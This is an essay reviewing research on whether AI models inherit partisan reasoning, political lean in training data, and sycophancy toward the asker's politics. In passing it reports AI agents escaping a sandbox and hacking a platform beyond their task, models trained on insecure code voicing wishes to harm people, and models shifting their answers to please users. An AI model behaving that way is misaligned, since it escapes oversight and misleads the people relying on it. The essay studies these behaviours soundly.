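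On her account, genes supply a "starter kit". They make us more tolerant of one another and more eager for social rewards than our primate ancestors were, lead babies to pay attention to faces and voices from birth, and make humans unusually good at general-purpose learning. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) divides the psychology of social norms in a similar way. She thinks its implicit processes come from genes and have many other functions in many species, while children construct the explicit processes, which are specific to norms, through social interaction.

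The idea extends easily to political coalitions, though neither work is about them. The pleasure of belonging to a group would come mostly from the starter kit. People would learn from others how to discredit a witness, when to demand more evidence and how to accuse an opponent of hypocrisy. They learn these things largely through words, so a model could learn them from text too. But nobody comes to enjoy belonging by reading about it. A model should therefore acquire a partisan's arguments more readily than a partisan's need to belong to a side.

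This argument gives us much reason to expect a habit in a model only if the habit is both learned and visible in text. Heyes warns that a mental mechanism is not a "pellet of information" that one person can plant in another's head. Children who learn to read get years of demonstrations, feedback and encouragement, while a model in pretraining gets only the written record. Some learned skills also leave little or no trace in text. In experiments that Heyes describes, people who had watched someone press a sequence of keys could reproduce it with their fingers in the same positions, but not with their hands crossed.

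### What prediction rewards

Even if partisan habits are visible in text, a model might predict the text without learning them, by memorizing what Democrats and Republicans each tend to say. A simple example shows why this wouldn't always work.

Suppose a forum has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, who discuss allegations against equal numbers of politicians from each party. When the accused belongs to the other party, 90 percent of posters call the allegation "credible" and 10 percent call it "fabricated". When the accused belongs to their own party, the percentages are reversed. A model has to predict which word comes next.

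Knowing only the poster's party doesn't help, because Democrats and Republicans each call half of all the allegations credible. Knowing only the politician's party doesn't help either, so the model has to combine the two and represent whether the accused is the poster's ally or rival. Training measures a model's error by how low a probability it gave the actual word. A model that always gives each word a probability of one half has an average error of 1 bit, and using the combination reduces this to about 0.47 bits. Training therefore pushes the model toward representing who is on whose side and how people act on it.

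A skeptic could reply that the model need only remember four cases, one for each pairing of parties. That would work on this forum, but human writing also contains feuds between football clubs, branches of families and users of rival programming languages. A general rule that people go easier on their own side would help with all of them, including feuds the model has never seen. Models might still memorize the common feuds and do badly on the rest, so "requires" is too strong in the second premise. Training rewards a model for learning the general rule but doesn't guarantee that it will.

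Some critics think a system trained only to predict words couldn't learn anything like coalitional or partisan reasoning. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) answer that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. They point out that evolution selects organisms for reproduction, yet nobody concludes that humans are "just next-child producers". The people who wrote the training text had motives, and a model that captures those motives can predict their writing better. Lupyan et al. (2026) go further in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, arguing that a powerful enough learner exposed to language will reconstruct many of the conceptual and causal structures that support human thought.

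This reconstruction could even include things that people don't have to learn. *Cecelia Heyes’s Cognitive Gadgets* (Gerrans, 2023), a review of Heyes's book, discusses a long dispute about grammar. Followers of Noam Chomsky argued that children don't hear enough to learn grammar by general-purpose learning, so some of it must be innate. Language models are general-purpose learners, and researchers have found patterns inside them that correspond to syntactic categories such learners supposedly couldn't acquire. Models also read far more than any child hears. So even if people are born with machinery for detecting alliances, a model might work out from text how that machinery behaves.

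### Motives that models lack

Learning how people act on a motive is different from having the motive. People defend their allies because they need allies, or at least their ancestors did, whereas a chatbot gains no allies by excusing a politician's misconduct.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes this kind of objection in essays about whether AI will try to dominate us. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) argues that selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, but not when breeders control it. Most dogs are friendly because people stopped the aggressive ones from reproducing. He thinks AI development resembles domestication because developers decide which systems to build and release, and they want agreeable ones.

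Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that we use the word "goal" for two very different things: the lasting drives of an evolved creature, which are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive, and the narrow target that someone gives a computer program. He makes a similar point about deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the deception helps its genes spread. A deployed language model has nothing comparable at stake, so he thinks it can show only the appearance of deception. By the same argument, partisan reasoning in a model would also be only an appearance.

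Boudry goes too far when he writes that AI systems will sit there forever if nobody asks them anything. Commenters on his essay point to a 2026 incident in which agents built on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Someone had given those agents a task, but they did much that nobody had asked for. The incident doesn't show that the agents needed allies, and Boudry may well be right that no current model does.

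The argument for inheritance concerns only what models write, so it doesn't depend on that need. Boudry himself accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. An assistant that dismisses good evidence against one party's politicians misleads its readers just as badly whether or not it has anything to gain.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers an explanation for why the pattern would appear without the motive, even though he thinks social drives are essential to how people behave. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he gives the example of seeing a man named Ahmed stand in line for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts would learn only that standing in line gets you ice cream, and would join the line only if they already wanted some. Most people also have some urge to fit in, so they copy others selectively. They become more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire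 takes it up, and less likely if someone they despise does.

A person learns mainly from allies, but pretraining has no such filter. When the next letter in a document is "a", training makes the model more likely to produce "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that the model also acquires human-like desires and habits, because they underlie the behavior. Since a base model learns from everyone, it should pick up every faction's debating tricks without becoming loyal to any faction.

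A later post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, applies this to a drive that Byrnes calls Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when others, even imaginary ones, seem pleased with them. He thinks it leads us to seek status, take pride in following norms and shun people who break them. Language models show some of the same behavior because they imitate people who have the drive. Some researchers think the imitation will break down as models become more powerful, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know whether they are right. The danger here is that a copied habit may work only in familiar settings. Unlike a person who needs allies and will look for them anywhere, a model may take sides only when a situation resembles the quarrels it has read about.

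An early experiment suggests that a model can acquire human biases without the motives behind them. Psychologists study how stories change in transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game in which each participant retells the previous person's version. People tend to preserve threats, bad news and information about social relationships. The usual explanations are evolutionary. For example, missing a danger generally does more harm than missing good news.

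Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the material from five of these experiments. They asked it to shorten each story, then to shorten its own summary, and then to do so once more. They repeated this process five times for each experiment and recorded how much of each kind of content survived.

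ChatGPT showed the same biases as people in all five tests. Its summaries kept a larger share of negative events than positive ones, by about 12 percentage points. They also favored social over nonsocial information by about 32 points, and information that fit gender stereotypes over information that didn't by about 6 points. When an event was ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag either to help her or to rob her, the summaries mostly gave it a negative interpretation.

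ChatGPT's biases were similar to people's overall, but it probably acquired them differently, since it has no ancestors whose survival depended on noticing threats. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that it learned the biases from text, because people had been more likely to remember and spread the kinds of content that appealed to them. Two differences from the human results fit this explanation. In the early steps of the original chains, people kept more of the information that contradicted stereotypes, while ChatGPT favored stereotypes from the first step. People also kept gossip and other social information equally well, but ChatGPT kept more of the gossip.

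The study has some limits. The largest gap, about 52 points, was for threats in product reports meant to help a friend decide whether to buy the product. One report warned that a running shoe could sprain your ankle, which any good summary should mention. The researchers tested only one model, with one form of request. ChatGPT had already gone through preference training, so the biases could have come partly from what human raters liked. None of the stories tested whether ChatGPT would favor one group over another. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that a model can show a bias without having the evolved motive for it.

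Post-training might also give models something closer to a motive. Marks and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a person flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means a dice problem, of a kind Claude usually prefers, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, Claude consistently gave a higher probability to the result it would prefer, while its base model usually stayed near 50 percent. This looks a lot like wishful thinking, and post-training produced it. The preference was about tasks, not allies, but the finding suggests that an assistant could have motivated habits that it didn't get from human text.

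### From many characters to one assistant

The third premise, that the assistant can draw on what the base model learned about partisans, has the best evidence. Much of it comes from research on models' internal activity, which Marks and colleagues review. Researchers can break that activity into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to some concept. Features found in a base model usually represent similar concepts after post-training. Some respond to human text that is sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic, and artificially activating one of these makes the assistant behave the same way.

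Other evidence comes from models trained to write insecure computer code, some of which began expressing a desire to harm people. In one such model, the feature that most strongly controlled this behavior was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The behavior did not appear when the user in the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this difference by the kind of character who would give each answer. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, but someone who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions. By the same logic, training an assistant to give one party's answers on a few issues might bring out a more thoroughly partisan character.

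Byrnes illustrates the same idea with invented numbers. Suppose an untrained model has a 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> chance of producing a certain difficult proof. After pretraining, the chance is 0.1 percent, and after post-training, it is 30 percent. Pretraining has raised the probability by a factor of 10<sup>47</sup>, and post-training by a factor of 300. On this view, post-training mostly promotes habits the model already has, but it is unclear how far that holds. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may simply be easier for researchers to find.

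It's much less certain that partisan habits show up by default. One reason for doubt is that imitating a partisan differs from being one. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theater. The chatbot begins with a range of possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. If a user writes like an angry Republican and gets an angry Republican reply, we learn mostly about the user's message.

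But even when the user gives no such clues, the Assistant's answers aren't necessarily neutral. Marks and colleagues describe research finding that models represent the Assistant as similar to helpful human professionals, and that base models already represent such people in much the same way. This could make partisan reasoning less likely by default, since people often expect professionals to keep politics out of their work. It could also give the Assistant whatever political opinions the training text associates with professionals.

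The Assistant may also learn from what people write about AI. Researchers trained a model on many sentences stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any examples of this. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. So if enough people write that chatbots favor one party, future chatbots might become more likely to do so. A model could inherit this bias from human text without imitating any human partisan.

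Another reason for doubt is that the biases of rival coalitions might cancel out. Suppose Democratic writers give a harassment allegation a credibility of 40 out of 100 when the accused is a Democrat and 60 when he is a Republican, while Republican writers do the reverse. If there are equally many of each, the average is 50 in both cases. If 60 percent of the writers are Democrats, the averages are 48 for an accused Democrat and 52 for an accused Republican, a gap of 4 points even though every writer has a double standard of 20.

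A partial reply is that opposing positions may cancel while the habit of favoring one's own side remains. If both sides are about equally biased, as Clark and colleagues expect, that habit is one of the few things the two sides' writing has in common. The reply is only partial because a model can't favor its own side until it has one. In the numbers above, even a double standard that everyone applies can disappear from the average.

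A model could take its side from a persona, from the person asking or from its own lean. If it reasons as a partisan even when neither a persona nor the person asking suggests a side, we should expect its double standard to favor the party whose positions it tends to share. A model could also adopt a different character in each conversation, in which case it might be strongly partisan every time and still look fair on average. Researchers should therefore look at the spread of its answers as well as the mean. They could also present both accused politicians in the same conversation and see how often the model favors one over the other.

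### Predictions that separate the possibilities

These arguments leave four main hypotheses about what an assistant does. It may copy positions that are common in its training text. It may imitate partisans, but only when someone gives it a persona. It may practice accommodation, shifting its answers toward what the person asking seems to want. Or it may engage in coalitional reasoning by default. More than one of these could be true of the same model, so the useful tests are those for which the hypotheses predict different results.

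Researchers could test for inherited group favoritism by telling a model that a coin toss has put it in one of two invented groups, then asking it to divide points between members of the two groups. They should not tell it to speak as a loyal member, because any favoritism might then just be role-play. They should also disguise the experiment, because many textbooks describe Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys, and a model that recognizes the setup may reproduce his result.

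An invented issue would be a better test of coalitional reasoning than an existing one. If political positions change with alliances, as alliance theory holds, then so does the text about existing issues, and a model could seem to reason from alliances by copying that text. A tester could instead invent an issue, such as a new harbor fee, and tell the model which groups would gain from it. Nobody has written about the fee, so the model would have no common position to copy.

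Researchers can test directly for a double standard with matched cases, such as the two accused politicians, as long as they ask the model for both its verdict and the weight it gives each piece of evidence.

Changing the asker means giving the model the same question from people with different politics. The results can be hard to interpret because people often side with whoever they are talking to, and coalitional psychology can explain that too. An assistant with a side of its own, by contrast, keeps favoring that side when the asker changes.

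The most revealing test may be a reported change of alliances. Suppose a dockworkers' union in an invented country leaves one party's coalition and joins its rival's, while its members' values and behavior stay the same. Researchers then ask the model to judge an illegal strike by the union. A model that reasons coalitionally and has come to favor one of the parties should judge the strike differently after the switch. Researchers would also need to ask the model who is now allied with whom. If it gets this wrong, an unchanged verdict may only mean that it didn't follow the story.

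The table shows what each hypothesis predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Test | Copying of common positions | Imitation only when given a persona | Accommodation to the asker | Coalitional reasoning by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary group labels | No favoritism, because the text contains no positions on invented groups | Favoritism only when told to speak as a member | Favors the asker's group | Favors its own group, even if told only that it belongs to it |
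| Issue bundles | Holds the most common position on each issue, even if the mixture fits no party | No party's bundle by default, but a full one with a partisan persona | Adopts the bundle of the asker's side | Holds one side's bundle and extends it to new issues according to which groups they help |
| Matched cases | Gives the evidence the same weight for both parties | Treats both parties alike by default, with a double standard that reverses when the persona does | Goes easier on the asker's side | Goes easier on the side it leans toward, without any persona or hint |
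| Change of asker | No change | No change, unless the asker assigns a role | Answers move toward the new asker's side | Keeps favoring the same side |
| Reported change of alliances | No change in its judgments | Judgments change only when it plays someone loyal to an affected side | Judgments change only if the asker's allies or rivals have changed | Becomes more lenient toward its side's new allies and harsher toward former ones |

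## Partisan lean and the political content of training data

The simplest of these hypotheses is that models copy positions that are common in their training text. Testing it requires measuring the political lean of both the model and the text. Both are hard to measure, and different methods have put the same chatbot on opposite sides of the center.

### Four ways to measure a lean

Most researchers have used questionnaires written for people. A popular one is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements about economic and social questions. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave it to eight models. The test's makers don't publish how they score each statement, so the researchers first had people and language models sort the statements by political direction.

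Each model's score for left-wing statements was the share it agreed with minus the share it disagreed with, and its score for right-wing statements was calculated the same way. Its lean was the right score minus the left score, divided by two, on a scale from -1 (left) to 1 (right). For example, a model that agrees with 9 of 10 left-wing statements and 2 of 10 right-wing ones, and disagrees with the rest, gets 0.8 for the left and -0.6 for the right, so its lean is (-0.6 - 0.8)/2, or -0.7. A model that agrees with everything gets zero, which is sensible because some models tend to say yes. All eight models leaned left on economics, with scores from -0.57 to -0.92.

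Questionnaires take little effort to run and repeat, but few people ask a chatbot to pick from a list of answers, and the result can depend on the list. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving two quizzes to seven chatbots, including Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, but a Pew Research Center quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Google's Gemini repeatedly refused to answer.

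Another method is to compare a model's answers with people's answers. If 80 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans favor a policy, and a model favors it in 75 percent of repeated runs, the model is much closer to the Democrats. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models with politicians by giving 66 models a questionnaire that 184 members of the Swiss National Council had also answered. All the models were close together, to the left of the average member.

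Researchers can also measure slant through vocabulary, by finding phrases that one party's legislators use more than the other's and counting them in the model's writing. In the United States, for example, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call the estate tax a "death tax". This method can detect slant in text that never takes a position, but it can also mislead. A model may write "estate tax" only because that is the tax's legal name.

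Finally, researchers can measure slant by asking readers to judge it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, which produced 180,126 judgments. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but because both groups agreed on its direction, it is hard to attribute the result to Republican suspicion of technology companies.

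Readers thought OpenAI's models leaned furthest left, about four times as far as Google's, which they could barely tell from neutral. Surprisingly, xAI's models came second, even though xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased answers and its founder, Elon Musk, has complained about "woke" chatbots. Apparently, a developer's politics don't reliably predict how readers will perceive its models.

Readers may perceive a slant because of what an answer omits. When the researchers asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence, and readers judged it left-leaning. But readers' perceptions don't measure accuracy, and Hall acknowledges that people may find a correct statement biased or a false one neutral.

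### Audits of newer models

Audits from 2026 mostly find that OpenAI's models lean left when testers force them to choose. They disagree about Grok.

In June, the Washington Post put political questions to several models and classified the arguments in their answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 70 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Grok leaned left more often than not, as did Arya, a chatbot that the social media company Gab built to be conservative. The Post limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). A limit that short pushes a model toward a single argument, although Gemini usually gave both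 sides.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a Swedish study that used longer tasks and got a different result. Before the country's election, six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 issues, ranging from balanced analyses to opinion pieces. The researchers compared the texts with the Swedish parties' positions and found that the models usually ended up near the middle, favoring no single party. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. This doesn't contradict the Post's result, because the political middle differs between Sweden and the United States, but it does show how much a measured lean depends on the country and the task.

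The most lopsided result comes from Convovo, a research and design studio, which asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in American elections and told them not to hedge. Both could search the web. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the counts. Convovo asked each model about 479 races three times, for 1,437 answers per model. GPT picked a Democrat or a Republican 1,111 times, and 1,082 of those picks (97 percent) were Democrats. Grok picked a Democrat or a Republican 1,038 times, and 952 of those picks (92 percent) were Republicans. Most of the remaining answers were refusals.

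Search results may have influenced Grok's choices. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39 percent of Grok's answers. When Convovo turned off search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Convovo made both changes at once, so it's unclear which one mattered. The consumer apps for Grok and GPT refused the original question.

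### Counting politics in the training data

Most companies keep their training data secret. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, therefore studied three models whose data is public: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these three partly because their training sets don't overlap.

The datasets are too large to read in full, so the researchers drew random samples. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document in a stream the same chance of selection even when the stream's length is unknown. The method keeps the first *N* documents, then adds document number *i* with probability *N/i*, replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample. They drew 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining data and 200,000 from each of the other datasets, except Olmo 3's preference data, which was small enough to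 process in full. They left out code and mathematics, then removed anything not in English.

Two language models then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with neutral covering everything from centrist editorials to recipes. If one model labeled a document neutral and the other labeled it left or right, the document got the left or right label. If one chose left and the other chose right, the label from one of the two models took precedence.

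| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones at every stage of training. Post-training data contains a smaller share of political text than pretraining data, but that text is skewed much more heavily to the left.

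Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,923 news articles that people had already labeled. It identified 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. Its left labels were correct 83 percent of the time, and its right labels 80 percent. On 145 political documents from Olmo's own training data, it identified 81 percent of the left-leaning documents and 89 percent of the right-leaning ones. It mostly errs by labeling left-leaning text neutral, as we might expect from language models that lean left themselves. The researchers conclude that they may have underestimated the share of left-leaning text.

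The classifier can also mislabel neutral documents as political, as it did with 14 percent of neutral articles in the news test. The error rate must be much lower in the training data, because the classifier labeled only about 6 percent of the main Olmo 3 sample as political. But neutral documents make up nearly all of that sample, so if it mislabels just 1 percent of them, they account for about a sixth of everything it counted as political. The ratio then depends partly on which political labels those documents received. The 145 training documents can't be used to estimate this error rate, because none of them was neutral.

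Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from well-known American news outlets, a check that doesn't rely on the classifier's choice between left and right. In Olmo 3's main pretraining data, 85 percent of the documents they matched came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list, or 79 percent, lean left.

The label "left" also covers more than party politics. The classifier's instructions list support for social justice as a sign of a left-leaning document. One cluster of political documents in the fine-tuning data has keywords such as "request", "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respect". Many documents in this cluster probably show an assistant declining to write something demeaning about a group. If the classifier counts them as left-leaning, the ratio of 6.29 partly reflects a company's wish to avoid insulting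 its customers, a wish many conservatives would share.

### From the data to the model

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues needed something more specific than left and right. They chose eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, freer markets and tighter limits on migration. Another language model then judged whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. The stance of a dataset on a policy is

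(*S* - *O*)/(*S* + *O*),

where *S* is the number of documents that support it and *O* the number that oppose it. Suppose 240 documents in a sample support a larger welfare state, 80 oppose it and thousands never mention it. The score is (240 - 80)/(240 + 80), or 0.5. Three supporting documents and one opposing document would give the same score, so it measures how one-sided the discussion is and not how much of it there is.

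To test the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, which help people find the party closest to their views. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated version, paired each version with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to every combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model scores near 1 or -1 on a policy if it consistently takes one side, and near 0 if its answers are inconsistent.

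They then correlated each dataset's eight scores with those of the model trained on it. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs. For Olmo 3, it was 0.92 between the base model and its main pretraining data, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.93 after preference training, with the later versions compared with the data for their own stage. Falcon 2, also a base model, reached 0.88. Only the correlation for Pythia, the third base model, was not statistically significant (0.66), and Pythia often failed to give a usable answer. So two of the three base models already matched their training data before any assistant training.

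This is what we would expect if models copy their data, but it is not strong evidence that they do. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of Olmo 3, so they are not independent. Each correlation is also based on only eight data points. For Falcon 2, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

A bigger problem is that the four pretraining datasets contain very similar stances, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.96. Falcon 2's answers would therefore match Olmo 3's data almost as well as its own, so we can't tell whether different data would have produced a different model. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish causation. The direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text with different mixes of political views and see whether their stances differ accordingly.

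### Copied positions or a party's package

Even if the training data does cause the lean, a model might have learned each position separately, in proportion to how often people argue for it. The lean would look like coalitional thinking only if the model had instead settled on one side and adopted all of its positions.

The correlation between Falcon 2's stances and its training data can't show whether the model copied the data or sided with the left, because the data leans left on every policy. By the paper's counts of supporting and opposing documents, a hypothetical left-wing loyalist that supported all four left-coded policies and opposed all four right-coded ones, always with equal strength, would correlate with that data at about 0.91. Falcon 2's actual correlation was 0.88.

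To distinguish copying from party loyalty, we need issues on which the common position in the data differs from the party's. The closest case in Ceron and colleagues' results is law and order, on which most of the datasets and most of the models have only a weak stance. A model loyal to a party should be as firm about policing as about welfare, so the models' weak stance favors copying. But this is only one issue out of eight, and people on the left also disagree with each other about the police.

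In addition to the questionnaire, Barmettler's study gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Eight models answered often enough to analyze. They agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted.

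This pattern is unusual for a consistently left-wing voter. Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has concrete drawbacks. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a cautious voter will disagree with them more often. Grok is the extreme case, voting yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejecting progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate.

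Some of the fall in agreement arises because the questionnaire had four possible answers and the referendums only two. The models also saw only a summary of each proposal, so a model loyal to a party would have had to infer the party's position. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models adopt all of a party's positions, at least when nobody mentions the party.

In Convovo's election test, GPT picked the Democrat almost every time, including in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it wasn't simply naming the likely winner. This doesn't necessarily show party loyalty, because a small but consistent preference is enough to produce the same result when the model must choose between two candidates. If a model agrees with the Democrat on six issues out of ten in every race, it will pick the Democrat in every race. American candidates now follow their parties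 so closely that voting by issue and voting by loyalty usually produce the same ballot.

The same ambiguity appears in international politics. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models posts by politicians from the governing and opposition camps of 23 countries. Most of the models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. The models may have taken Ukraine's side, or may have repeated the most common view of the invasion in English-language writing. An invented issue, such as the harbor fee, would be a better test than any of these.

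### Facts and the quality of sources

Some of the lean might not be political. If one party rejects a well-established fact, such as climate change, a model that states the fact will seem to favor the other party. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six AI systems in conversations with users of different politics. The systems behaved very differently from one another on abortion, but five of the six held the same position on climate change and Nazism regardless of the user's politics, which would be strange to call partisan.

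This can explain only part of the lean. Accepting climate science gives a model a reason to favor limits on emissions, but no fact about the climate settles how generous unemployment benefits should be. Hall chose the death penalty as an example because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which values matter most, and readers saw a slant there too. A fair test would also include facts that are awkward for the left, such as nuclear power's low number of deaths per unit of energy. A model that follows the evidence should state these as readily as facts that are awkward for the right.

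Ceron and colleagues' ratios give little support to a related suggestion, that developers prefer carefully written sources and that the people who write them tend to be on the left. Olmo 3's midtraining data, which its developers filtered for quality, is the least lopsided of the six datasets, at 1.66. The data for Falcon 2 and Pythia, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated, leans further left than either of Olmo 3's first two stages. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't rule out an effect of quality. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to compare the politics of a single collection of text before and after filtering.

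## How answers change with the politics of the person asking

Most tests of political lean give a model a question without saying who is asking. In real conversations, users often reveal their politics, and an accommodating assistant will shift its answers to suit them. Preference training may encourage this, since people tend to like answers that agree with them.

An assistant that accommodates each user's politics can look partisan in any single conversation. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each ask about a harassment allegation against a Democratic politician. The accommodating assistant doubts the allegation when talking to the Democrat and believes it when talking to the Republican, while an assistant loyal to the Democrats doubts it in both conversations, even though this annoys the Republican. Coalitions value members who defend them in front of a hostile audience, so a speaker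 who changes sides with each listener would make a poor ally.

A model can have its own political lean and also shift its answers toward the user's politics, so we need to measure both. If we score its answers to a liberal and a conservative on the same scale, the average of the two scores measures its lean, and the gap between them measures how much it accommodates the user. A loyal partisan would have a strong lean and no gap, while a speaker who only accommodates would have a large gap and an average near the center.

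### An experiment that changed only the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center quiz that sorts people into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's national surveys. The surveys record how Democrats and Republicans answered each question, so the researchers could check which group a model's answer was closer to.

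They first asked every question without an introduction. They then repeated the Political Compass, the quiz and the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, with introductions that said who was asking. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat." The questions and answer options stayed the same. They collected 30,990 responses in total.

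The researchers compared answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers must be moved along the scale to match another. Suppose Democrats split 70, 20 and 10 percent between "favor", "neither" and "oppose", and Republicans split 20, 20 and 60 percent. If the model answers "favor", matching the Democrats means moving 20 percent of the answers one step and 10 percent two steps, a distance of 0.4. Matching the Republicans takes a distance of 1.4, so the model is closer to the Democrats. The researchers also divided each distance by the largest possible one.

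When the asker gave no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 questions. When the asker introduced themselves as a conservative Republican, this share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, a drop of 28 to 62 points depending on the model. Five of the six models also moved from left to right of center on the Political Compass. A progressive introduction changed the share less, raising it to between 85 and 93 percent. Measured by distance, the models moved about eight times as far toward the Republican asker as toward the Democratic one.

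When the asker was a conservative Republican, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to Democrats on only 14 or 15 percent of the questions. Models that consistently favored the left would not answer this way. Averaged over the two partisan askers, their share is close to 50 percent, so by this measure their answers differ greatly between the two askers but have almost no overall partisan lean.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that accommodation also explains part of the lean that ordinary tests find, because models assume that an unidentified asker wants a left-leaning answer. To test this, they had the models name the answer the asker wanted to hear before giving their own on the 30 most divisive questions. When the asker was unidentified, the models named the option most typical of Democrats 75 percent of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11 percent of the time. They named the Democratic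 option 87 percent of the time when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat and 19 percent when the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican. In a separate test, 94 percent of the models' descriptions of the unidentified asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or someone similar.

### Ceilings, role-play and imagined researchers

A ceiling effect can explain most of the difference between the two introductions. A model that is already closer to Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move left. Relative to the room available, the two introductions had similar effects. Going by the published ranges, the progressive one reduced the number of answers closer to Republicans by roughly 40 to 70 percent, and the conservative one reduced the number closer to Democrats by roughly 40 to 80 percent.

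The ratio of eight is also unstable. Democrats' answers are spread over several options while the model gives only one, so its distance from them can rarely reach zero. By this measure, a model that switches from a typical Democrat's answer to a more extreme one moves away from Democrats. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive introduction changed the mean distance from Democrats by 0.000, compared with 0.150 for the conservative one, and dividing by a number so close to zero can produce almost any ratio.

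Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling effect could produce the asymmetry. But they argue that models with real left-wing commitments should resist a conservative asker, and they found that the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right (*r* = +0.80). With only six models, the 95 percent confidence interval for this correlation runs from about -0.03 to 0.98.

The correlation could also arise if the models end up at the same position, because those that started further away would have moved more. Suppose two models start at -1.2 and -0.4 on the Political Compass, and both end at +0.5 after the conservative introduction. The first has moved 1.7 points and the second 0.9. This would happen if both models were trying to please the asker, but also if both were playing the same conservative character.

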